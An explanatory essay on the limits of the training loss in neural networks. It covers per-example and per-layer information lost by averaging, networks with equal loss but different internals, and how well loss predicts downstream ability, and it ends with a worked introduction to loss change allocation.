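# What a neural network's loss does not show about its layers and training examples

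## What a training loss measures and what averaging removes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a programmer gives it examples with known answers, measures how far its outputs are from those answers, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. The usual measure of the gap is the loss, which is the average error over a set of examples. The people running the training also watch the loss to judge progress. The loss is a single number, even for a large language model with billions of parameters spread over dozens of layers and trained on trillions of fragments of text.

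### Layers, parameters and examples

In *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, Alasmary (2026) builds a small network that classifies images of handwritten Arabic digits. The input is the 64 pixel values of an 8 × 8 image. A first layer of 32 nodes computes 32 numbers from the input, a second layer of 16 nodes computes 16 numbers from those, and a last layer of 10 nodes computes ten scores, one for each digit. The first two layers are called hidden layers because they sit between the input and the output, and the last is called the output layer.

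Every node multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. Here that function is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the node's activation. The weights and biases are the parameters, and this network has 2,778 of them.

Introductions to neural networks often describe hidden layers as detectors of features, such as fur or claws in a picture of an animal. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses that description, then warns that nobody tells a real network which features to look for. The network finds patterns in the data, and people later recognise some of those patterns as features. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a given hidden layer has learned.

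Alasmary's network learns from 60,000 images, the training data. Another 10,000 images, the test data, are not used to adjust the parameters; they show whether the network can handle images of digits it was not trained on. During a long training run, engineers also periodically save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that they can later examine the network as it was at that moment.

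### Two models with the same average

Each example i has its own error, the per-example loss ℓ_i. In Alasmary's network this is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, summed over the output nodes. With n examples, the loss is the average:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ_i

(Alasmary calls this average the "cost". "Loss" is the more common word.)

Suppose a simpler network has a single output, with no squeezing curve on it, and must answer +1 for yes and −1 for no. Two models are tested on the same four cases. The first has learned nothing and outputs 0 for every input. It is off by 1 on each case, so its per-example losses are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The second gives exactly the right answer on three cases and the opposite answer on the fourth, where it is off by 2. Its per-example losses are (0, 0, 0, 2). Both models have an average loss of 0.5.

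Lowering the average loss limits how large any single loss can be, but the limit is loose when there are many examples. Since a squared error is never negative, an average of L over n examples allows any single loss up to n × L. In the example, that is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is the loss the second model has. The digit network might have an average loss of 0.001 over its 60,000 images. A fully confident wrong answer has a loss of 1 (half for the digit wrongly chosen, half for the digit missed), so this average allows up to 60 such mistakes. The average would be the same even if all 60 were sevens written in one particular style.

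*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found that the distribution of per-example losses becomes heavy-tailed at a certain point in training, so that a few very large losses dominate the mean. The paper also reports that a converged model ends with a low error on every example, which would make the heavy tail temporary. Averaging also obscures when learning happens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) shows that a language model's smooth loss curve can consist of many abrupt drops on single tokens (words or pieces of words), each at a different time.

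### The loss as a training signal and as a report

The loss guides training and helps people monitor it, and people who complain about the loss often confuse the two uses. Training uses far more detail than the people monitoring it see.

The standard way to train a network is gradient descent. For each parameter, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

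Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It runs an example forward through the layers and compares the output with the correct answer. The mismatch gives each output node an error signal, which is the slope of that example's loss with respect to the weighted sum inside the node. The calculation then works backwards through the layers. To get a hidden node's error signal, it multiplies each error signal in the next layer by the weight connecting the two nodes, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the steepness of the hidden node's activation curve. The slope for any weight is then the activation at the start of the connection times the error signal at its end.

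With many examples, each one keeps its own column of error signals, and in Alasmary's derivation these columns stay separate all the way back to the first layer. They merge only when the algorithm forms the slopes for a layer's weights W:

∂L/∂W = (1/n) Σ δ_i a_iᵀ

Here a_i is the vector of activations that enter the layer on example i, and δ_i is the vector of the layer's error signals on that example. Each product δ_i a_iᵀ is one example's gradient for the layer, and summing over i removes the distinction between examples.

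Most training uses a small random group of examples, called a mini-batch, for each update. Alasmary's code uses 128 images at a time, which makes 469 updates in one pass through the training data. In a single update, 128 × 2,778 = 355,584 slopes can be computed from the columns, one for each parameter on each image. Summing over the images leaves 2,778 slopes, and the loss on the mini-batch is one number.

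The training signal keeps each layer's slopes separate, because every layer needs its own to update, but it combines the slopes from different examples. *ZEMA* (Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz, 2026) describes a training algorithm that takes smaller steps where the examples disagree. It has to recover the information about disagreement, which an ordinary backward pass loses when it sums over the examples. On a language model with 162 million parameters, a direct implementation took 59% more time per step than the standard optimiser AdamW, but a more careful one took only 4.6% more.

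For a long time, gradients for individual examples were hard to obtain partly because of software. Goodfellow (2015) noted in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that most frameworks then could not compute a separate gradient for each example in a mini-batch. *Traceprop* (2026) recovered these gradients from a normal batched pass for the small extra layers that some fine-tuning methods add to a model. They pointed in exactly the same direction as the gradients from running each example alone.

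The two models with equal loss show what the signal can and cannot distinguish. With this loss, the slope with respect to the output is the output minus the correct answer. For the model that always answers 0, the slope has size 1 on every case. For the other model it is zero on the three solved cases and has size 2 on the failed one, so the whole of the next update comes from the failure. Gradient descent therefore treats the two models quite differently, though their loss is the same. But the sum can also hide things from the training itself. Suppose two of the four correct answers are +1 and two are −1. In the first model, two examples then push the bias of the output node up and two push it down, equally hard, and it stays where it is. (*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) scores cancellation of this kind from 0 to 1. This case would score 1.)

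The loss curve shows none of this. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training language models, gives an example from the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 processors. The engineers had split the model's weights between pairs of processors and mistakenly given both halves the same random seed, so the halves started from correlated values. The loss went down and its curve looked fine. The engineers noticed the problem only after about a trillion tokens, when tests on intermediate checkpoints showed the model doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. They restarted the run from the beginning.

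The fault did affect the loss. When the team trained a smaller model with and without the split, the split version had a consistently higher loss. The engineers needed both loss curves to see that something was wrong, and they had to compare the weights to find out what it was.

### What the number leaves open

Montisci (2024), in *A Free From Local Minima Algorithm for Training Regressive MLP Neural Networks*, makes the general criticism that using the loss as the only indicator of performance fails to distinguish the roles of the network's parts or the relevance of individual training examples. This criticism is about what the loss shows, though Montisci's remedy also changes the training signal. The criticism covers three questions that require different kinds of evidence.

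A training loss does not show which layers reduced the error. Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019) point out in *Introducing LCA* that one part of a network might do all the learning while another part is useless, and that the loss alone would never reveal this. The gradient has separate entries for every layer, but it doesn't show which layers reduced the error either, because it describes what a small change to the weights would do now, not what many thousands of actual changes did, some of which undid others. Loss change allocation, the method Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) propose in *LCA*, divides each change in loss among the parameters that moved. Layers can also keep changing while the loss is flat. In Montisci's test run, the average error stayed constant for stretches while the weights kept changing, and later it began falling again.

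A training loss also does not show what the hidden layers and the output layer each learned. Montisci considers networks with one hidden layer and a linear output layer. The hidden layer has to transform the inputs so that a linear formula can turn them into the right answers, and the output layer has to learn that formula. Given the hidden layer's activations, ordinary linear regression will find the best one. A high loss could mean that no linear formula fits the hidden layer's features, in which case regression does not help. The same loss could also occur when the features are good but the output layer's weights are not yet well fitted, and a quick regression would then repair the network.

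The remaining question is which examples mattered. Researchers want to know an example's influence, meaning how the model's behaviour would change if they removed the example from the training data or gave it a different weight. This is easy to confuse with having a high loss. In the model with losses (0, 0, 0, 2), the three solved cases contribute nothing to the next update. But if they were training examples, they may well have contributed a great deal to earlier updates, which could be how the model came to solve them. A list of per-example losses at the end of training would not show those earlier contributions.

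### In what sense training is a black box

Montisci calls training by the loss alone a "black-box approach", a phrase with several meanings. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out a few that philosophers and computer scientists use. Rudin separates models that are too complex for anyone to follow from models that a company keeps secret. Boge separates how a network learns from what it learns. Søgaard asks both why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and why the training data led to its parameter values.

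Whoever trains a neural network can read every parameter at every step. Stein and Raidl (2026) start from this fact in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns that a trained network has encoded, from learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training and of the phenomena that arise along the way. Because learning opacity persists even with full access to the training process, they look for its sources in the process itself and identify three.

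Training is sensitive to the weights' starting values. In work by He and colleagues (2015), a network learned its task with one scheme for drawing random initial weights but failed to converge with another that differed in only one setting. Training also involves feedback. Each weight's step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, so every step affects all later steps. This makes it hard to divide credit between layers, since the effect of changing one layer depends on the other layers. Finally, training is sensitive to the training data and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), a change to one training image, too small to see, flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

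Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be a different learning process. Their argument applies more strongly to predicting training than to measuring it afterwards. Much of the understanding they find lacking is the ability to anticipate roughly how training will go without running the calculation, and on their evidence even experts often cannot do that. But a researcher who could not have predicted what a layer would do can still compare checkpoints to see what it did, or retrain the network without a certain example and compare the results. Feedback and sensitivity make such results harder to interpret and generalise, but they do not prevent researchers from collecting them. Someone who watches only the loss lacks information for a more ordinary reason, which is that the computer had the details a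 moment earlier but was not programmed to keep them.

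## How networks with equal loss can differ, and how much the loss still predicts

More detailed records of the loss cannot distinguish all networks, because two networks can have different weights in every layer and still give the same output on every possible input. Any loss computed from those outputs is then the same for both networks, including the loss on each example.

### Different weights, same function

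The easiest case to check uses the ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes computes

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and b₁ are the hidden layer's weights and biases, and W₂ and b₂ are the output layer's. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). So if someone multiplies W₁ and b₁ by c and divides W₂ by c, the changes cancel:

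(W₂/c) ReLU(cW₁x + cb₁) + b₂ = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the hidden layer's weights and biases by 100 and dividing the output layer's weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. Large weights are therefore not evidence that a layer matters. The same rescaling works between any two neighbouring layers of a deeper ReLU network.

The gradient does change. It shrinks by a factor of c for W₁ and grows by a factor of c for W₂. With c = 100, the next step of plain gradient descent, relative to the size of each layer's weights, is 10,000 times smaller for the hidden layer and 10,000 times larger for the output layer. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore learn mainly in different layers at the next step, which is a problem for methods that divide credit between layers.

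Hidden nodes also have no fixed order. Swapping two nodes in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. Alasmary's digit network, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 nodes, has 32! × 16! such orderings, or about 5.5 × 10⁴⁸ versions of the same function. Language models have further symmetries. Their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, use two of their weight matrices only as a product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two has no effect on the output.

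These differences are fairly harmless, since the rescaled or reordered network does the same calculation in different units or a different order. A more interesting question is how much the outputs reveal about the calculation itself. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) worked out how many inputs are needed to determine what a network computes, first using only its outputs and then using the activations of every layer.

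For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, a network's outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to determine its function, where q is the number of parameters. If the hidden activations are also known, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough, counting the input as a layer, and for almost all networks this also determines the weights. For Alasmary's network, 5,557 inputs are enough with outputs alone, and 65 with hidden activations.

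The smaller number comes from simple algebra. A node in the first hidden layer has 64 weights and one bias, which makes 65 unknowns. Someone who sees the node's activation can undo the sigmoid, so each input gives one linear equation in those unknowns, and 65 inputs give 65 equations. The next layer works the same way, with the recorded activations as its inputs. Someone who sees only the outputs has to solve for all the layers at once.

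A finite set of outputs is not enough, in general, to determine the function a ReLU network computes. For any finite set of inputs, including a training set, Sarangi and colleagues can construct two networks, each with three hidden nodes, that give the same outputs on those inputs but different outputs somewhere between them.

They also tried the reconstruction in practice, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of four nodes and a sawtooth output. A second network, trained to match the outputs, failed to reproduce the function. When they instead fitted each layer to the recorded hidden activations, they recovered it almost exactly. The sawtooth is unusually hard to fit, and the failure may be partly due to gradient descent, which can miss a solution even when the outputs determine it. A two-layer attention network with random weights is a fairer test. They needed nine inputs to copy it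 essentially exactly from its hidden activations, and about 31 from its outputs alone.

Hidden activations also helped with a more practical task, predicting a network's test accuracy. Sarangi and colleagues trained a model to do this from other networks' responses to a fixed set of inputs. For networks that read photographed house numbers, the agreement between predicted and true accuracy rankings was 0.957 (1 is perfect), against 0.873 for an earlier method that used only outputs. On four other collections of image classifiers, the gain was 0.012 or less.

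### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Networks that agree on the training examples can differ very widely elsewhere. The standard demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class, then trained ordinary networks on it without changing any settings. The table gives their results, in per cent, for training without randomly cropped images or a penalty on large weights, the usual aids against overfitting.

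| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 nodes | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 nodes | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

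The networks reached a training loss of about zero on random labels, even though those labels taught them nothing that could help on new images, where guessing would score 10%. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fit the training set when random noise replaced the pictures, and they began to do so sooner than with random labels on real pictures. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

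When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the training error was zero at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks had learned whatever real pattern remained and memorised the rest. Memorising does not require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each, so 120,064 weights are enough for the 60,000 digit images of 64 pixels.

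The two kinds of network were trained on different labels, so anyone who knows which labels were used can tell them apart. But labels can't explain the differences among the four networks in the table's true-label columns. All four were trained on the same images and labels and reached 100% accuracy on them, yet their test accuracy ranged from about 51% to 86%.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for learning theory. A classical explanation for good generalisation is that a learning method can express only fairly simple rules. Such a method should have had a high training error on random labels. These networks fitted random labels, so their success on true labels needs some other explanation.

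The loss on test data reveals memorisation, but a network that scores at chance on that data may still have learned something in its hidden layers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that were trained first on images with random labels and then on fresh images. Training on random labels could help the later training, because the network had still learned something about the images. Under other conditions it could hurt, because the later layers had specialised in fitting the random labels.

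### Equal loss on new text, unequal usefulness

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Engineers usually check this loss on held-out text, so memorisation is less of a worry. But the loss doesn't directly measure how well the model does on later "downstream" tasks, such as answering questions, which is what they care about.

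Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether equal pre-training loss guarantees equal downstream results. They generated artificial sentences from a random grammar, so they knew the true probability of every token and could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained two 235-million-parameter models with the same architecture, one normally and one with an added objective meant to worsen the downstream results without raising the loss. They tested each model by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its hidden features to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

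The normal model had a loss of 3.204 and the sabotaged one 3.206. On one task, the probe scored 89.9% on the normal model and 83.1% on the sabotaged one. On another, it scored 49.2% and 42.3%, and the sabotaged model did worse than a normal model with only 9 million parameters. Liu and colleagues also considered a look-up table whose features are the correct probabilities. Its loss is perfect by definition, but it scored 71.2% and 39.7% on the two tasks, below both trained models.

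The look-up table shows why networks with equal pre-training loss can differ on a downstream task. The loss depends on the final probabilities, while the downstream task reuses the hidden features and discards the old output layer. Many sets of features produce the same probabilities, and some of them keep information about the sentence that the probabilities don't contain.

Models with equal loss also differed in downstream accuracy when nobody had deliberately sabotaged them. Larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of generated text. Downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

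Liu and colleagues connect these gains to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters move slightly from their trained values. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. A lower trace means a flatter solution. On a third grammar task, the trace was 8.01 for the normal model and 19.34 for the sabotaged one. They prove, under some assumptions, that the random noise of mini-batches keeps pushing a model towards flatter solutions even at the lowest possible loss.

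In a toy example from the paper, the model sees strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets, one of them masked, and must fill in the missing bracket. It can reach zero loss with two hidden nodes that count the surplus of one bracket over the other, or with a large number of nodes with random weights. The downstream task is to count the surplus in arbitrary strings, and the paper proves that the flattest solution almost certainly transfers to it.

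Flatness is unlikely to be a full explanation, however. In a ReLU network, the rescaling described above multiplies the second derivatives of one layer by c² and divides those of the other by c², so it can make a network look very sharp without changing what the network computes. Flatness therefore can't be what makes features good, though it may still help identify good features among networks that come from ordinary training.

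### The same picture drawn in two ways

In all these cases, some further test distinguished the networks. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied a case where no test of the outputs could distinguish them. Their networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so running one over all positions draws a single picture, which is the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden node's activations over all positions also form a picture, so the inside of the network is easy to inspect.

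Visitors to the website Picbreeder "bred" images by choosing which ones should be the parents of the next generation. One network from the site draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two skulls look identical.

The hidden layers of the two networks differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct hidden pictures. In the trained copy, the hidden pictures are a patchwork, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network computes one idea in several disconnected pieces, which also interfere with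 each other.

They then changed single weights gradually and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense as changes to a skull. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images and with ReLU nodes. It also held when they examined other combinations of the activations instead of individual nodes.

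This is good evidence that identical outputs can come from very different internals, but much weaker evidence about large models. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and the paper a position paper, and they chose which weight changes to display, though they published all of them. The two networks also had different histories. People selected the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull over many generations for whatever looked promising, while the copy was trained only on the final image. For large models, the paper relies on anecdotes. For example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in three out of three attempts with chickens, ducks and geese.

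The skull network's internals matter only if someone wants to change the network, for example to make it draw another face. People who fine-tune a pre-trained model are also adapting an existing network, so its internals matter to them.

### The case for the loss

Engineers still rely on the loss, for good reasons. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 sets of tasks, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to school mathematics.

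Plotted against loss, the scores for the three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did equally well if their losses were equal. The rank correlation between loss and score (−1 would mean every fall in loss came with a rise in score) was −0.947 or stronger on 10 of the 12 sets, and −0.996 on two of them. The weakest correlations were −0.804 and −0.831, for two collections of exam questions.

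Almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the loss, so correlations like these make the loss look like a slightly better predictor than it is. The overlap between model sizes is stronger evidence, and it held up in further checks. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and their results again largely fell on shared curves. So did published results for Meta's LLaMA models, except for the largest model early in training, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

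On the exam questions and the mathematics problems, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Researchers had called such abilities "emergent" because they seemed to appear only in large models. Du and colleagues instead tie them to a level of loss, which a smaller model can also reach with enough data. The threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gave to the right answer. An engineer can therefore use the loss to judge which models should be equally able, but someone who had only seen results at losses above 2.2 could not have predicted the improvement.

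Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 6,000 checkpoints and to models with quite different designs. They fitted curves of the form

L_test ≈ K (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

where L_train is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions, the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. With the training data fixed, changing the model's size, its optimiser settings or the way it splits text into tokens hardly moved the curve. Even replacing Llama, which uses attention, with Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state, made little difference. Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot.

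The formula here predicts another loss, which is easier than predicting accuracy. Mamba never beat chance on one set of science questions, yet the formula fitted its test loss there just as well. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) likewise found that downstream loss changes smoothly with training loss, without emergent jumps. This need not contradict the threshold at 2.2, because a model can get better at predicting the wording of a correct answer long before it can pick that answer from four options.

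By 2026 some researchers were treating the relation between loss and capability as a working rule. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and assume it when they use small models to choose between designs for large ones. In their version, models that share training data and have equal loss should have equal capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities will be.

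Predicting the task scores of larger models from the losses of small ones is harder than matching the scores of models with equal loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on such predictions and found a close fit to a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Even when all models follow the same curve from loss to task score, the curve can bend in ways that the small models' results don't reveal. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results from fitting benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using the loss. Its predictions were better than those from methods that estimate the loss first.

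### Where the prediction fails

The condition about training data matters because people often compare models from different companies. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same average loss can score differently on the same tasks. It suggests that some tokens are much more informative about a given ability than others, but an average gives them all equal weight.

Du and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about what happens when the data is fixed. Du and colleagues reply that the equal-loss differences in the artificial-grammar experiments arise only near the lowest possible loss, and that real language models are far above it. They also note that they test models by prompting them, without further training. Both points were reasonable in 2024. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, have since found a large difference in ordinary pre-training,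 using prompted benchmarks.

Nexus changes how the optimiser combines mini-batches. Standard training adds up the gradients of several mini-batches, all computed at the same parameter values. Nexus instead takes a small step on a copy of the model after each mini-batch, then passes the copy's total movement to the optimiser as if it were the gradient. This favours parameter values where the gradients from different kinds of text point in similar directions, so the model is near a good solution for each kind rather than merely at a compromise between them.

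A model with 3 billion parameters reached a loss of 1.606 with standard training and 1.602 with Nexus. Nexus raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44% to 59%. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, though accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 32.8% to 29.6%. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the two losses were the same to three decimal places, and the average rose by only 1.7 points.

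Chen and colleagues also tried another optimiser, Muon, which lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised the average score by 2.3 points. So a lower loss did help, but Nexus got a similar benefit with almost no reduction in loss. The loss on other text would have given some indication of this benefit, since Nexus lowered it by 0.012 on a separate collection, but nobody would have predicted a 15-point gain on GSM8K from that drop.

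Smaller exceptions are common. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in how strongly training shrinks their weights. Lower loss usually went with better downstream results, but in three of the five groups some models with lower loss did worse. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), after the same 250 billion tokens, a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

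Outside language, a model's accuracy after fine-tuning can get worse even as its loss improves within a single pre-training run. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models pre-trained on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Between the 29th and 49th passes through the data, one model's loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after fine-tuning dropped from 59.05% to 57.07%.

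These exceptions are compatible with correlations of −0.99. Du and colleagues compared checkpoints over a wide range of losses, from models that could do very little to fairly capable ones, and loss ranks models well over such a range. The exceptions mostly involve models with similar losses, where other differences can outweigh a small gap in loss. Engineers often compare models with similar losses because they are choosing between two good versions of the same model.

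### Predicting ability and explaining it

The loss predicts average ability across different kinds of models because it does not measure how a model works. Llama and Mamba process text differently, but when trained on the same data they fall on nearly the same curve relating loss to average score. The loss alone gives a decent forecast of either model's average score but does not show which model it came from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the two designs arrive at similar internal solutions. More points on the curve would not settle this, because networks that work differently inside can fall on the same point, as the two skull networks would.

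A forecast of the average loss is often enough to decide how much data and computing power to use for the next model. It does little to explain why Nexus gained 15 points on school mathematics and lost three on science questions, or to identify which layers hold features that a new task could reuse.

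## Dividing a fall in loss among parameters and layers

Researchers can use loss change allocation (LCA), a method from Lan and colleagues, to find out which layers lowered the loss during training. At each training step, LCA multiplies the change in each parameter by the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. The product is the parameter's share of the change in loss. Adding the shares over all of a layer's parameters and all steps gives that layer's total.

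### Splitting one step

Suppose a training step moves the parameters from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. The loss has a value at every point on the straight line between the two. Over a very short stretch of that line, the loss changes by slope times distance, summed over all parameters. Adding up the stretches gives the whole change, which is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path:

L(θ_{t+1}) − L(θ_t) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

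Here ∇L is the gradient. Since each parameter moves along the line at a constant rate, its part of the integral is its total movement times its average slope on the way:

A_{t,i} = (θ_{t+1,i} − θ_{t,i}) × (average of ∂L/∂θ_i along the line)

A_{t,i} is the LCA of parameter i at step t. A negative value means the parameter's movement lowered the loss, and a positive value means it raised the loss. Lan and colleagues call these "helping" and "hurting". The value is zero if the parameter doesn't move or if the loss is flat in the direction it moves.

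Dividing the change in loss at each of T steps among K parameters gives a table of T × K signed numbers in the same units as the loss. The numbers for one step add up to the change in loss at that step, and the numbers for one layer over the whole run add up to that layer's contribution.

The slopes must come from the loss on the whole training set, even though training uses mini-batches, because mini-batch slopes can give a meaningless answer. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, parameter i moves by −η g_i, where g_i is its slope on the current mini-batch. Multiplying that movement by the same g_i gives −η g_i², which is never positive, so no parameter would ever seem to raise the loss. Lan and colleagues criticise Zenke and colleagues' earlier measure of parameter importance because it uses the mini-batch gradient and so overestimates each parameter's contribution.

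### A network with two weights

The arithmetic is simple in a network with one hidden weight w, one output weight a and a fixed input of 1. The network predicts aw, the correct answer is 4, and the loss is ½(aw − 4)².

The parameters start at w = 1 and a = 2. The prediction is 2 and the loss is 2. The slope with respect to w is (aw − 4)a = −4, and the slope with respect to a is (aw − 4)w = −2. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step of gradient descent raises w by 0.2 to 1.2 and a by 0.1 to 2.1. The new prediction is 2.52 and the new loss is 1.0952, so the loss has fallen by 0.9048.

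The quickest way to split this fall is to multiply each parameter's change by its slope at the start of the step. The result is 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8 for w and 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 for a. This first-order approximation totals −1, which overstates the fall because both slopes became shallower during the step.

Simpson's rule gives a better average. It takes the slope at the start, the middle and the end, and counts the middle one four times:

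average slope ≈ (start + 4 × middle + end) / 6

| Weight | Slope at start | Slope in middle | Slope at end | Average | Movement | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | −4 | −3.5773 | −3.108 | −3.5695 | 0.2 | −0.7139 |
| a | −2 | −1.9195 | −1.776 | −1.9090 | 0.1 | −0.1909 |

The two values now add up to −0.9048, the actual change. The hidden weight receives 79% of the credit. (Simpson's rule is exact here because the slopes along the line are cubic polynomials. In a real network it is an approximation.)

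### How much the correction matters

Lan and colleagues use the same formula, which they call a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard technique for following a curve numerically. Here it is equivalent to Simpson's rule. If the result for a step is still off by 0.001 or more, they divide the step into smaller pieces and measure more slopes.

They tried the method on networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of photographs. The table shows runs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on mini-batches. The errors compare the sum of all LCA values with the true change in loss. A negative error means that the method overestimated the fall.

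| Network | Parameters | First-order error | Corrected error | Parameters helping at an average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three fully connected layers, no momentum | 84,060 | −4,250% | −0.27% | 53.7% |
| Digits, three fully connected layers | 84,060 | −171% | 0.001% | 57.8% |
| Digits, LeNet | 808,970 | −275% | 0.02% | 54.0% |
| Photographs, ResNet | 273,066 | −1,190% | 0.03% | 50.7% |
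| Photographs, AllCNN | 1,371,658 | −1,372% | 0.14% | 51.1% |

For a 20-layer ResNet, the first-order sum was about 13 times the actual fall in loss. Figures from Zhou and colleagues imply that the loss fell by about 3.3 in one such run, so the first-order sum would have been more than 40. A fall that large is impossible because this loss cannot go below zero.

The errors are so large because parameters often swing from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. If the loss is ½x² and a step moves x from 1 to −1, the loss is the same before and after. But the slope at the start is 1, so the first-order estimate of the change is 1 × (−2) = −2. Simpson's rule averages the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step, which are 1, 0 and −1, and correctly gives zero. In a real run, the first-order estimate makes this mistake at thousands of steps, nearly always in the same direction.

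### The same loss with opposite credit

The two-weight network can also start from w = 2 and a = 1, where the prediction and the loss are again both 2. The slope is −2 for w and −4 for a, so one step gives w = 2.1 and a = 1.2. The prediction is then 2.52 and the loss is 1.0952, as before, but w now receives 0.1909 of the fall and a receives 0.7139.

The fall in loss came mostly from the hidden weight in one run and mostly from the output weight in the other. Neither the loss nor the predictions reveal this difference, because the two runs have the same loss and the same predictions both before and after the step.

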